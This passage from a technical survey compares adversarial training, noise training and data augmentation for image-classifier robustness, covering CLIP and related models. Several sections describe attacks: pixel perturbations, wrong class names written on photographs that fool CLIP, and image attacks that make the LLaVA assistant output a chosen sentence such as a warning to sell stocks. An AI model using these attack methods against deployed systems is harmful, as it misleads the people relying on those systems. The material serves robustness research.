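| All 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |
| Impulse noise | 51.5% | 58.7% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |

Most corruptions move an image more than ten times as far as the best training radius of 0.1, so the benefit on corruptions extends well beyond that radius, but resistance to attacks doesn't extend much past it. A developer who wants protection at the larger radii common in attack research has to give up some or all of the gain on corruptions. No radius helped with fog or altered contrast, and even the smallest did some harm there.

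Hendrycks and Dietterich had already found that one defense, adversarial logit pairing, helped more with natural changes than with attacks. It trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked version. Other researchers soon found attacks that defeated it, but it made the network's answer about 40% less likely to change during sequences of slightly altered pictures, such as a photograph that tilts a little more in each frame.

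### Overfitting to one strength of noise

How effective adversarial training looks also depends on the baseline. The obvious baseline is training on Gaussian noise, but studies disagreed about how much that helps with other corruptions, reporting anything from no benefit to a large one. Kireev and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to a detail of the training procedure.

If every training image gets noise of the same strength, the network can overfit to that strength. The noise added to a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.05 nearly always has a total length close to 2.77, so the network trains only on images in a thin shell at that distance from the originals. Training doesn't control how the network behaves closer to the originals. Kireev and colleagues measured such a network's loss at many noise levels and found it was lowest just below σ = 0.05. The loss was higher for stronger noise, as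 expected, but also for weaker noise.

Leaving half of the training images clean fixes this, and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. On the 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was 46.7% with noise on every image, slightly worse than with ordinary training, and 55.2% with noise on half of them. Adversarial training doesn't have this problem, perhaps because its perturbations are much smaller than the noise.

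Rusak and colleagues also left half of the images clean, and tuned the strength of the noise. Their ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Some of that gain comes from training on a corruption that is in the test, but accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1% when the three noise corruptions were excluded. On ImageNet, training with simple random noise improved corruption robustness more than adversarial training did at any radius that Kireev and colleagues tried.

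### Why fog and contrast behave differently

The most developed explanation for the mixed results concerns spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns. Broad stripes (low frequencies) carry gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and narrow stripes (high frequencies) carry fine detail. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) measured which frequencies each corruption changes. Gaussian noise changes all frequencies equally, so it has proportionally more high-frequency content than a photograph. Many kinds of blur remove or alter fine detail. Fog and contrast changes act mainly on low frequencies.

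The researchers then added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same L2 norm, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the very lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training made networks far more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. With random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either the adversarially trained network or the noise-trained one.

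This suggests that both kinds of training teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb. If so, simply removing the fine detail should have a similar effect. Yin and colleagues put a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, in front of a network that had no special robustness training:

| CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary | Noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
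|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| Average accuracy | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 86.1% |
| mCE | 100 | 98 | 108 | 89 | 64 |

Like the two training methods, the filter improved accuracy on images with noise and blur and reduced it on images with fog and altered contrast. Its average accuracy was slightly higher than theirs. On this dataset, a filter may therefore reproduce much of adversarial training's effect on accuracy under corruption.

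The table also shows that the ranking of two training methods can depend on the score. Adversarial training has a higher average accuracy than ordinary training but a worse mCE, which here uses the ordinary network as its baseline. The ordinary network rarely fails in fog, so the adversarially trained one makes 2.7 times as many errors there, which raises its mCE considerably. Its large improvement on shot noise only halves the errors, which affects the mCE less.

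AutoAugment, in the last column, trains networks on a varied mixture of image edits that its developers tuned for ordinary accuracy. Yin and colleagues left out the brightness and contrast edits because they overlap with the benchmark. AutoAugment was the only method in the table to improve accuracy in fog and at altered contrast, though its ImageNet version was still less robust than an ordinary network at some frequencies.

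The frequency account fails for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, and accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though the network had become more robust to single low-frequency waves. If matching frequencies were enough, accuracy should have risen. They suspect the training failed because a network can ignore fine detail and still recognize the object, but can't ignore low frequencies, which hold so much of a photograph's content.

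*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that a neural network's frequency sensitivity also depends on the dataset, the training method and the network's design. This fits the dispute over adversarial training, where results on CIFAR-10 often failed to hold on ImageNet.

### What frequencies mean for attacks

Attacks on an ordinary network contain more high-frequency content than natural images do, so several groups proposed JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, as a defense. But an ordinary network has weaknesses at nearly every frequency, so an attacker can search the low frequencies instead. After adversarial training, attacks shift toward lower frequencies even without compression. The attacks that still succeeded against Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a frequency profile close to that of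 natural images.

Some attacks require almost no search. Yin and colleagues added a single wave pattern with an L2 norm of 24 to ImageNet photographs, and at certain frequencies accuracy fell below 10%, although people could still recognize the objects. An attacker who knows one of these frequencies can add the same wave to every picture without querying the model again. By comparison, Rusak and colleagues found that random Gaussian noise had to reach a norm of 39 before an ordinary ResNet-50 got half of the photographs wrong.

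### Training for corruptions, testing under attack

Training on varied image edits has produced the best results on corruptions. In experiments by Kireev and colleagues, AugMix, which blends several randomly edited copies of each picture, reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through another neural network, reached 85.3%. Adding L2 adversarial training to AugMix raised its accuracy to 88.3%, so the adversarial search was finding useful errors that the edits had missed.

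High scores like these don't show how a model does under attack. Rusak and colleagues measured that directly for networks trained on noise, using white-box attacks on ImageNet photographs:

| ResNet-50 training | No attack | L2 attack, ε = 0.12 | L-infinity attack, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

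Noise training helped against both attacks without reducing accuracy on unaltered photographs, but the attacks were extremely weak. An L-infinity budget of 0.001 is a quarter of one step on the 255-step brightness scale, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 31 times as large. Even so, the network trained on noise lost 47 points of accuracy, while the adversarially trained one lost two. Rusak and colleagues ran the test only to check that noise training hadn't made the network easier to attack, and the result supports little beyond that conclusion.

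An attacker can also attack a model in bad weather. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how well 706 adversarially robust models withstood attacks on data that differed from their training data. Their adversarial robustness fell by an average of 18%, 31% and 24% in the benchmark's three settings. Robustness measured on clear, familiar pictures therefore overstates a model's protection in other conditions.

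### The worst case within natural variation

A middle course is to search for failures, but only among changes that could plausibly occur. Rusak and colleagues did this for noise. In their method, adversarial noise training, a small second network generates noise and learns to make it as harmful as possible to the classifier, while the classifier learns to withstand it. Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate change for every image. Here the generator can choose only the distribution from which the noise comes:

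min over θ of max over φ of the average of L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ drawn from the distribution p_φ.

φ stands for the generator's parameters, and the length of δ is fixed. In the basic version, the generator treats every pixel separately, so it can't draw patterns.

Even this limited search found noise that caused an ordinary ResNet-50 to make mistakes at a median length of about 16, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise. Adversarial noise training gave far more protection against a renewed search of the same kind than plain Gaussian training did. A new generator, trained from scratch against the finished classifier, needed a length of 95 after adversarial noise training but only 32 after Gaussian training.

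The search added little on corruptions other than noise. The classifier scored 47.7%, compared with 47.1% for training with well-tuned Gaussian noise. A second version let the generator produce patterns up to three pixels wide, which look a little like snowflakes. Accuracy on snow rose to 39%, from 36% with the basic version and 33% with ordinary training. On fog, both versions did slightly worse than the ordinary network, as one might expect, since the generator can't produce patterns as broad as fog.

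Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, extended the idea to weather and lighting. They first train a generator G on photographs taken under different conditions, so that it can turn a clear street scene into a snowy one. The classifier then solves a min-max problem in which the adversary controls the generator's settings instead of the pixels:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ of L(θ, G(x, δ), y) ].

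The generator G's setting δ might control how heavy the snow is or how dark the scene becomes. The search can follow the gradient, or try several random settings and keep the worst. The images can differ from the original by much more than a pixel budget would allow and still show something a camera might record. But the search covers only the conditions G has learned to produce. If G has learned only snow, the model gets no training against fog or against an attacker who changes pixels directly.

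## New photographs: ImageNet classifiers and CLIP

Simulated fog and blur imitate conditions found in real photographs, but a model that does well on the simulations can still fail on new photographs. Taori and colleagues tested this by running 204 published ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. The models included 86 with some form of robustness training and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Robustness training, including adversarial training, rarely helped on unaltered photographs. Larger and more varied training data helped more often, though in 2020 the gains were mostly small.

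OpenAI later trained CLIP on much more data, 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP recognizes drawings and unusual photographs far better than most earlier classifiers, but it is no harder to attack, and in some tests it is easier.

### Resisting attacks and recognizing new photographs

ImageNetV2 is a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Models without robustness training all score lower on it than on the original test set. A line fitted to their scores predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 from accuracy on the original set almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00. A model has effective robustness if it scores higher on ImageNetV2 than this line predicts.

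Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness to simulated corruptions and to gradient-based pixel attacks in the same way. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had almost no correlation with effective robustness to attacks (−0.05) and a weak correlation with effective robustness to corruptions (0.24). If learning to resist attacks made a model more reliable in general, the models that did best under attack should also have been above the line on ImageNetV2.

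These correlations would probably be low in any case, because models differ little in their distance from the line on ImageNetV2. Among the more accurate models, even the best were only about two points above it. ImageNetV2 also contains few rare scenes, because it was collected like the original test set. But the results were similar on other natural shifts, including ObjectNet, which shows objects in a wide variety of settings.

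Some simulated changes predicted natural robustness better than others. Models that performed well on images with Gaussian blur or altered brightness tended to do somewhat better on newly collected photographs. But training on images with these changes didn't produce substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

### Neighboring video frames

Adversarially trained models did gain on one kind of unaltered picture, frames from videos. Two of the test sets consist of short runs of frames that people see as nearly identical. Each test scores a model on one frame from each run, and then on the frame it handles worst among up to ten on either side.

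Adversarially trained models lost less accuracy than expected between the single frame and the worst one. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on the first video set and 4.9 on the second. But their accuracy was so low to begin with that they still did worse than ordinary models on the worst frames. Adversarially trained ResNet-50 models scored an average of 8.5 points lower than ordinary ones on those frames in the first set and 0.7 points lower in the second.

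The test picks out the unedited frames that the model fails on, so it is a small adversarial search among natural pictures. The differences between neighboring frames are also slight, like the pixel changes in adversarial training. Of all the natural tests, this one most resembles adversarial training, but the transfer was still too small to make adversarially trained models the better choice.

### The dispute over drawings and sculptures

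Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the conclusion that robustness training does little for natural shifts. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's own annotators had instructions to leave such pictures out. The results for a ResNet-50 were as follows:

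| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| Ten times as much labeled data | 93.0% | 37.2% |
| Random speckle noise | 91.9% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity, ε = 4/255 | 74.9% | 31.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% |

Combining the image edits of DeepAugment and AugMix in training raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by more than ten points, with almost no loss on ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as clear evidence that robustness training can help with natural shifts. Their explanation is that ordinary networks rely too much on texture, which a drawing or a plush toy does not share with the real object, and that training on varied distortions reduces this reliance.

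Adversarial training again narrowed the gap between the two tests, from 56 points to 43.5, while lowering both scores. But Taori and colleagues, who added ImageNet-R to their own tests, found one adversarially trained model that beat its ordinary counterpart on it by 5.7 points and had an effective robustness of 22.7 points. The two studies tested different networks, and this model had extra layers that remove noise from the network's internal features, which may account for part of the gain. Still, it is the clearest case among these classifiers of training against pixel attacks improving accuracy on a natural shift.

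The two groups disagree more about how far the measurements generalize than about the measurements themselves. Taori and colleagues accept that DeepAugment with AugMix works on ImageNet-R, where they put its effective robustness at 11.2 points, but they point out that some models trained on extra data did better, reaching up to 29.1 points. Hendrycks and colleagues found no method that helped everywhere. They trained classifiers to recognize types of business from Google StreetView pictures of storefronts in North America, then tested them on storefronts in France. Error rates roughly doubled, and none of the augmentation methods helped much.

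They also disagree about how to interpret gains from more training data. A model pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures did better on ImageNet-R, but Hendrycks and colleagues discount this gain because Instagram is full of drawings and other renditions, so a cartoon lighthouse is not a rare input for such a model. The same objection applies to any model trained on the web. Broad training data may make formerly rare inputs familiar without improving the model's handling of inputs that are still rare.

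### When more data helps

The gains from extra data were uneven. On the newly collected photographs of ImageNetV2, a ResNet trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several models trained on Instagram pictures had 1.5. One model trained on Google's internal collection of 300 million images had −0.23, while another that used the same collection had 1.1. This second model still lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with an expected loss of 8.6.

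Taori and colleagues then shrank ImageNet to see whether effective robustness would fall. They trained models on as little as one thirty-second of the images, and separately on as few as 125 of the 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the same line. More of the same kind of picture therefore raises accuracy without making a model more robust than its accuracy predicts. If data can improve effective robustness, its variety probably matters more than its volume, although none of these experiments used a set larger than ImageNet.

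### How CLIP classifies a picture

CLIP has an image encoder f and a text encoder g, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. During training, CLIP sees a batch of pictures and captions and learns to make each picture's list similar to that of its own caption and different from those of the other captions. To classify a photograph x, it compares the picture with one sentence c_k for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfinch", and chooses

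the class k with the largest cos(f(x), g(c_k)).

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is largest when two lists point in the same direction. Because the classes are given as text, CLIP can sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes without training on ImageNet. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) looked for classifiers that reached at least 75% on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under natural shifts. Only three of more than two hundred models qualified: CLIP's largest version and two similar models, ALIGN and BASIC. All three learned to match images with text from at least 400 million examples.

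Smaller models in the same analysis suggest that CLIP's robustness came from the kind of data or the way of training, and that the large dataset mainly raised accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on 12 million image-text pairs kept 72% of its accuracy under natural shifts, about the same share as CLIP's own ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million. A conventional ResNet with almost the same ImageNet accuracy as the 12-million-pair model kept only 27%.

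None of the models met the same standard on simulated changes such as noise, compression and stylized textures. The largest CLIP model kept 68% of its accuracy on these, while a conventional classifier kept 82%. The analysis did not include attacks.

### The same network with and without web data

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) did include them. It compared CLIP's ResNet-50 with a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so the two image networks have similar designs but very different training.

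| Test | Standard ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1% | 60.5% |
| ObjectNet | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| White-box attack (BIM) | 0.1% | 0% |
| Attack computed on another network (BIM) | 56.2% | 54.3% |
| Black-box attack (SPSA) | 59.6% | 29.8% |
| Wrong class name written on the picture | 68.7% | 22.6% |

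On ImageNet-R, CLIP was 25 points more accurate, despite being 16 points less accurate on ImageNet. Its lead on ImageNet-A means less than it seems to, because that set contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues had found that once a model was more accurate than a ResNet-50, each further point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. When Wang, Jia and colleagues compared two vision transformers instead, the standard one scored 50.6% on ImageNet-A and CLIP's scored 49.4%, although CLIP still led by 27 points on ImageNet-R.

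The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255. With full access to the model, they defeated both networks completely, so web data gave no protection. The largest difference was under SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates which direction to go from how the outputs respond to small random changes. The standard network kept more than three quarters of its ordinary accuracy and CLIP kept about half of its own, so CLIP's lower starting accuracy doesn't explain the gap. The typical change needed to fool CLIP was also about nine times smaller, less than one step on the 255-step brightness scale.

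CLIP and the standard ResNet-50 did about equally well against attacks computed on another network, a ResNet-152. But this test probably favors CLIP, because the ResNet-152's weaknesses are likely to be more similar to the standard ResNet-50's than to CLIP's.

Wang, Jia and colleagues printed a wrong class name at eight random places on each photograph. The standard network lost some accuracy, presumably because the letters covered parts of the object, but it almost never gave the printed class as its answer. CLIP gave the printed class 40% of the time. It had learned from web captions that words in a picture often name what the picture shows, so an attacker can mislead it with a pen and a label, without computing anything.

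### Overlap with the training data

CLIP might also do well on test photographs because its training data included them, or near copies of them. Since the full training set isn't public, Wang, Jia and colleagues used a published part of it, 100 million Flickr pictures and videos. They removed every test image that closely resembled a picture in that collection and tested CLIP again. Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on Stylized ImageNet, whose artificially altered pictures are unlikely to be on the web. They conclude that overlap between training and test images accounts for at least part of CLIP's apparent robustness to natural shifts.

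The size of the effect is uncertain. The test covers only part of the training data, and the rest could overlap more. But removing familiar-looking pictures may also remove easier ones, which would lower accuracy even if CLIP had memorized nothing. Overlap on ImageNetV2 also can't explain CLIP's largest advantage, on drawings and other renditions, and CLIP was less accurate than the standard network on ImageNetV2.

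### Fine-tuning CLIP against attacks

Adversarial training makes each training step several times more expensive, so researchers first tried adding it to a finished CLIP model. The two best-known methods, TeCoA and FARE, adjust only the image encoder and use only ImageNet pictures, typically for two passes through the set. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, set out what each one optimizes. TeCoA solves

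min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over x′ within ε of x of −log p_θ(y | x′) ],

where p_θ(y | x′) is the probability that CLIP assigns to the correct class sentence for the attacked picture x′. FARE ignores the labels and solves

min over θ of the average, over training pictures x, of [ max over x′ within ε of x of ‖f_θ(x′) − f₀(x)‖² ],

where f₀ is the original image encoder. TeCoA teaches the encoder to keep naming the right ImageNet class under attack. FARE teaches it to give an attacked picture the same encoding that the original CLIP gives the clean one.

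In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on natural shifts and under attack. They also tested ΔCLIP, their own model, which they trained adversarially from the start. The attacked accuracies below were measured on 1,000 pictures from each set, using a white-box attack with a budget of 4/255. A dash marks a model they did not attack.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A, attacked | ImageNet-R |
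|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, size L | 75.5% | – | 70.8% | – | 87.8% |
| OpenAI CLIP, size L, larger pictures | 76.6% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 89.1% |
| OpenCLIP, size L | 72.8% | – | 46.5% | – | 84.9% |
| TeCoA, ε = 2/255 | 80.1% | 35.7% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 80.1% |
| TeCoA, ε = 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% | 3.0% | 74.4% |
| FARE, ε = 2/255 | 74.5% | 17.4% | 40.6% | 1.2% | 85.5% |
| FARE, ε = 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% | 2.6% | 80.2% |
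| ΔCLIP, size H, larger pictures | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% | 21.6% | 91.3% |

OpenAI's CLIP with larger input images correctly classified 77.5% of the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A, but none of them under attack. TeCoA with a budget of 4/255, applied to the version of CLIP in the first row, raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet to 42.5% but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 70.8% to 19.8%.

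Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain this 51-point drop. With the smaller budget, TeCoA raised ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 80.1% but lost 38 points on ImageNet-A. Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting, in which the encoder adapts to ImageNet's fairly narrow range of pictures and loses some of what it had learned from the web.

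The adversarial search probably adds to the damage. For both methods, doubling the budget with the same training pictures improved accuracy under attack but cut accuracy on ImageNet-A by another 13 to 17 points. The table has no version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet without attacks, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from the search and how much from the pictures.

Waseda and colleagues found that the target of the adversarial search also affects accuracy. TeCoA's attacks push a picture away from its class name but leave much of its other content intact, so training on them does less to protect that content. The researchers had another model write a detailed caption for every ImageNet picture, then trained CLIP against attacks that pushed pictures away from both their captions and their original encodings. Across 16 other datasets, the resulting model averaged 51.6% accuracy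 without an attack, compared with 43.3% for their TeCoA model and 50.3% for FARE. It was also the most accurate under attack on 12 of the 16.

### Adversarial training on web-scale data

Wang, Xie and colleagues trained ΔCLIP's image encoder adversarially on a collection of a billion web pictures instead of a narrow fine-tuning set, using both the original captions and machine-written ones. To reduce computation, they began with small pictures and weak attacks, then used larger pictures and stronger attacks in two later stages. The encoder processed about 5.8 billion examples in all, and training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

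ΔCLIP reached 60.0% on attacked ImageNet pictures, 17.5 points more than the best fine-tuned model, and 91.3% on ImageNet-R, more than any other model in the table. A model can therefore both resist pixel attacks and be accurate on natural shifts, at least for attacks of this size. ΔCLIP also reached 21.6% on attacked ImageNet-A pictures, where every fine-tuned model scored 3% or less.

It is much harder to say how much of this came from adversarial training. ΔCLIP has a larger image encoder than the TeCoA and FARE models and was trained on different images, with partly machine-written captions. A fair comparison would need a model of the same size trained on the same data without adversarial training, which the table doesn't include.

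How much adversarial training appears to reduce accuracy on the rare photographs in ImageNet-A depends on the baseline. ΔCLIP, which is adversarially trained, scores 31 points below OpenAI's best CLIP in the table but level with OpenCLIP, an undefended model trained on a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs. Wang, Xie and colleagues note that OpenAI's private training data tends to produce high scores on ImageNet-A.

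ΔCLIP's robustness is also limited on images unlike typical web pictures. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, ΔCLIP scored 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for OpenAI's CLIP. Under attack, ΔCLIP's score fell to 5.0%.

### From CLIP to models that answer questions

Many systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP to encode the pictures. LLaVA, an open model, passes CLIP's encoding to a language model. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that an attack changing each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range cut LLaVA's accuracy on a standard set of questions from 71.5% to 0.3%. When they replaced the encoder with ΔCLIP, accuracy was 74.8% without an attack and 59.6% with one.

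Training the whole system on attacked pictures afterward helped mainly against stronger attacks. It raised accuracy at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about five points. The same training failed completely when it started from the ordinary CLIP encoder, so the added defense depended on the earlier one.

Other attacks tried to make the system output a particular sentence, such as a warning to sell one's stocks. These attacks always succeeded against ordinary LLaVA, and the changes to the pictures were hard to see. They often failed against the defended system at a budget of 16/255, and some of the resulting pictures contained visible fragments of the target sentence. This is close to writing text on the picture, an attack that CLIP is vulnerable to and that requires no computation.

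### Cheaper defenses and the strength of the attack

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep CLIP's broad accuracy by changing less of the model. They replaced parts of an ordinary CLIP model with the matching parts of a fine-tuned one, starting at the input. On one dataset, replacing only the first layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%, and replacing the next step as well raised it to 80.7%. Replacing deeper layers added little. On a dataset of flowers, unlike the ImageNet pictures used for fine-tuning, replacing deeper layers reduced accuracy both with and without an attack.

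The first layer had learned to suppress fine detail, much as Yin and colleagues had found in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The next step produced nearly the same output for every picture. Nie and colleagues imitated both effects in an otherwise unchanged CLIP, with a blur filter and a fixed set of values that they tuned on 2,000 attacked pictures. Across 16 datasets, the modified model's average accuracy was 67.0% without an attack, close to the original model's 69.8%, and 57.2% under attack.

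The reported accuracy under attack is probably too high. In the same tests, TeCoA lost only 1.4 points to an attack with a budget of 4/255. Waseda and colleagues used the same standard suite of attacks and the same budget on a similar group of datasets, and TeCoA fell from 43.3% to 21.8%. Another attack that Nie and colleagues used did no more damage at 4/255 than at 1/255, although a larger budget should allow more. Both results suggest that the search ended before it found the strongest attacks. Accuracy on clean pictures doesn't depend on the attack, so the finding that small changes preserve more of CLIP's breadth is more reliable.

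Another approach leaves the model unchanged and processes each picture as it arrives. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found that adding a little random noise to an attacked picture changes its encoding less than adding it to a clean one. The attack seems to move the picture into a region where the encoding hardly changes. When their defense detects this stability, it alters the picture to move its encoding away from where the attack put it. An attacker who knows the rule could search for pictures that fool CLIP but respond normally to noise. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks have defeated earlier defenses of this kind.

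### Newer models and searches over whole scenes

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models, including six fine-tuned with TeCoA or FARE, which train models to resist invisible pixel changes. The fine-tuned models scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects carrying real printed or handwritten labels with the wrong name, both lower than ordinary CLIP.

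SigLIP2, a newer family of image-text models, did best in nearly all of these tests. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied or better-chosen training data may be the reason. The tests did not include pixel attacks, so they don't measure how well SigLIP2 would resist one.

The most recent test combines natural-looking pictures with a search for failures. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) start with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model generates variants of the caption, with changes such as a new setting or a second object, and a filter discards implausible wording. An image generator then draws each scene, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly is still there. The procedure keeps the picture that is hardest for an old ResNet-50 and repeats the process from its caption, up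 to three times. One resulting picture shows a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup in front of a blurred pond, with tiny planets circling it.

Four ImageNet classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy after one change, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Generated pictures with no added changes lowered accuracy by at most a point, so the models weren't failing merely because the images were artificial. The failures also carried over from the ResNet-50 to much stronger classifiers. Eight current vision-language models, from families including Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, lost about 23% of their accuracy on questions about pictures found with the help of a smaller model. Sivakumar and colleagues did not test the GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

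Some of these failures may come from mislabeled pictures. When people checked a sample, they couldn't find the named object in about one in six of the pictures that the detector had accepted. A search for the hardest picture tends to favor mislabeled ones, so their share in the final test sets could be higher. They are unlikely to explain all of the fall from 77% to 24%, but they make its size uncertain.

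Sivakumar and colleagues also compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially and two trained with image edits to handle natural shifts. None of the three did significantly better than the ordinary one on the searched scenes. Six quite different classifiers often had the same hardest scene, most commonly one with a hot-air balloon added.

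## Misleading backgrounds and adversarial training

Adversarial training can make an image classifier rely more on the background. This helps against some attacks, because the attacker has more features to change, but it hurts performance when a familiar object appears in an unusual place. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, derived the effect for a linear model and looked for it in twenty adversarially trained networks. The effect appeared consistently after training against L2 attacks, but much less consistently after training against L-infinity attacks.

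### Core and spurious features

A mallard is a waterbird wherever it is. Its bill, feet and plumage are core features, which determine the correct label. The water around it is a spurious feature, which usually accompanies the label but doesn't determine it. A classifier that relies on the water will do well on most photographs of mallards but may fail on a naturally rare input, such as a photograph of a mallard in a forest.

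The Waterbirds dataset makes this failure measurable. As *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes, the dataset's makers cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds are in a forest. In the test images, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

### Why an attack makes the background useful

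Moayeri and colleagues studied linear regression, in which a model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to predict a number Y. In their setting,

Y = ⟨X, θ_opt⟩ + W.

X is the list of features, ⟨X, θ_opt⟩ is their weighted sum, and W is random noise with standard deviation σ_w. The ideal weights θ_opt are zero for every spurious feature. Features are normally distributed, and spurious ones may be correlated with core ones. To make the squared error as large as possible, an attacker can add to X any change δ whose Lp norm is at most ε.

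Theorem 1 gives the average squared error under this attack for a model with weights θ:

L_{p,ε}(θ) = c₂σ_θ² + (c₁σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)².

Here σ_θ² is the average squared error without an attack. It equals (θ − θ_opt)ᵀΣ(θ − θ_opt) + σ_w², where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, and it is lowest when θ = θ_opt. The constant c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80, is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, and c₂ = 1 − c₁² is about 0.36.

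The term ε‖θ‖_q is the furthest the attacker can move the prediction. It depends on the size of the weights, measured in the norm dual to the attacker's L_p norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual norm is the L2 norm for an L2 attacker, the L1 norm (the sum of the weights' absolute values) for an L-infinity attacker, and the largest absolute value of any weight for an L1 attacker.

The formula holds because the best attack always pushes the prediction further from Y, which adds ε‖θ‖_q to the absolute error. Squaring the new error and averaging gives σ_θ² + 2c₁σ_θε‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q², which is the formula in expanded form.

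Given enough data, ordinary training minimizes only σ_θ² and puts no weight on the spurious features. Adversarial training also has to keep the norm of the weights small, and using a spurious feature can do this with little increase in σ_θ².

Suppose there are two features, one core and one spurious, that carry the same signal in the training data, so that X₁ = X₂. The ideal weights are (1, 0), but (½, ½) gives identical predictions and the same σ_θ. The weights differ only in how far an attacker can move the prediction:

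| Weights (core, spurious) | L2 attacker | L-infinity attacker |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ε | ε |
| (½, ½) | 0.71ε | ε |
| (0, ⅓), with a spurious feature three times as large | 0.33ε | 0.33ε |

Splitting the weight between two features cuts its L2 norm from 1 to 0.71, which weakens an L2 attacker, who now has to divide the budget between them. With ε = 0.5 and σ_w = 0.1, the average squared error under attack falls from 0.34 to 0.19. The split doesn't help against an L-infinity attacker, who can change every feature by ε at once, because the L1 norm of the weights stays at 1.

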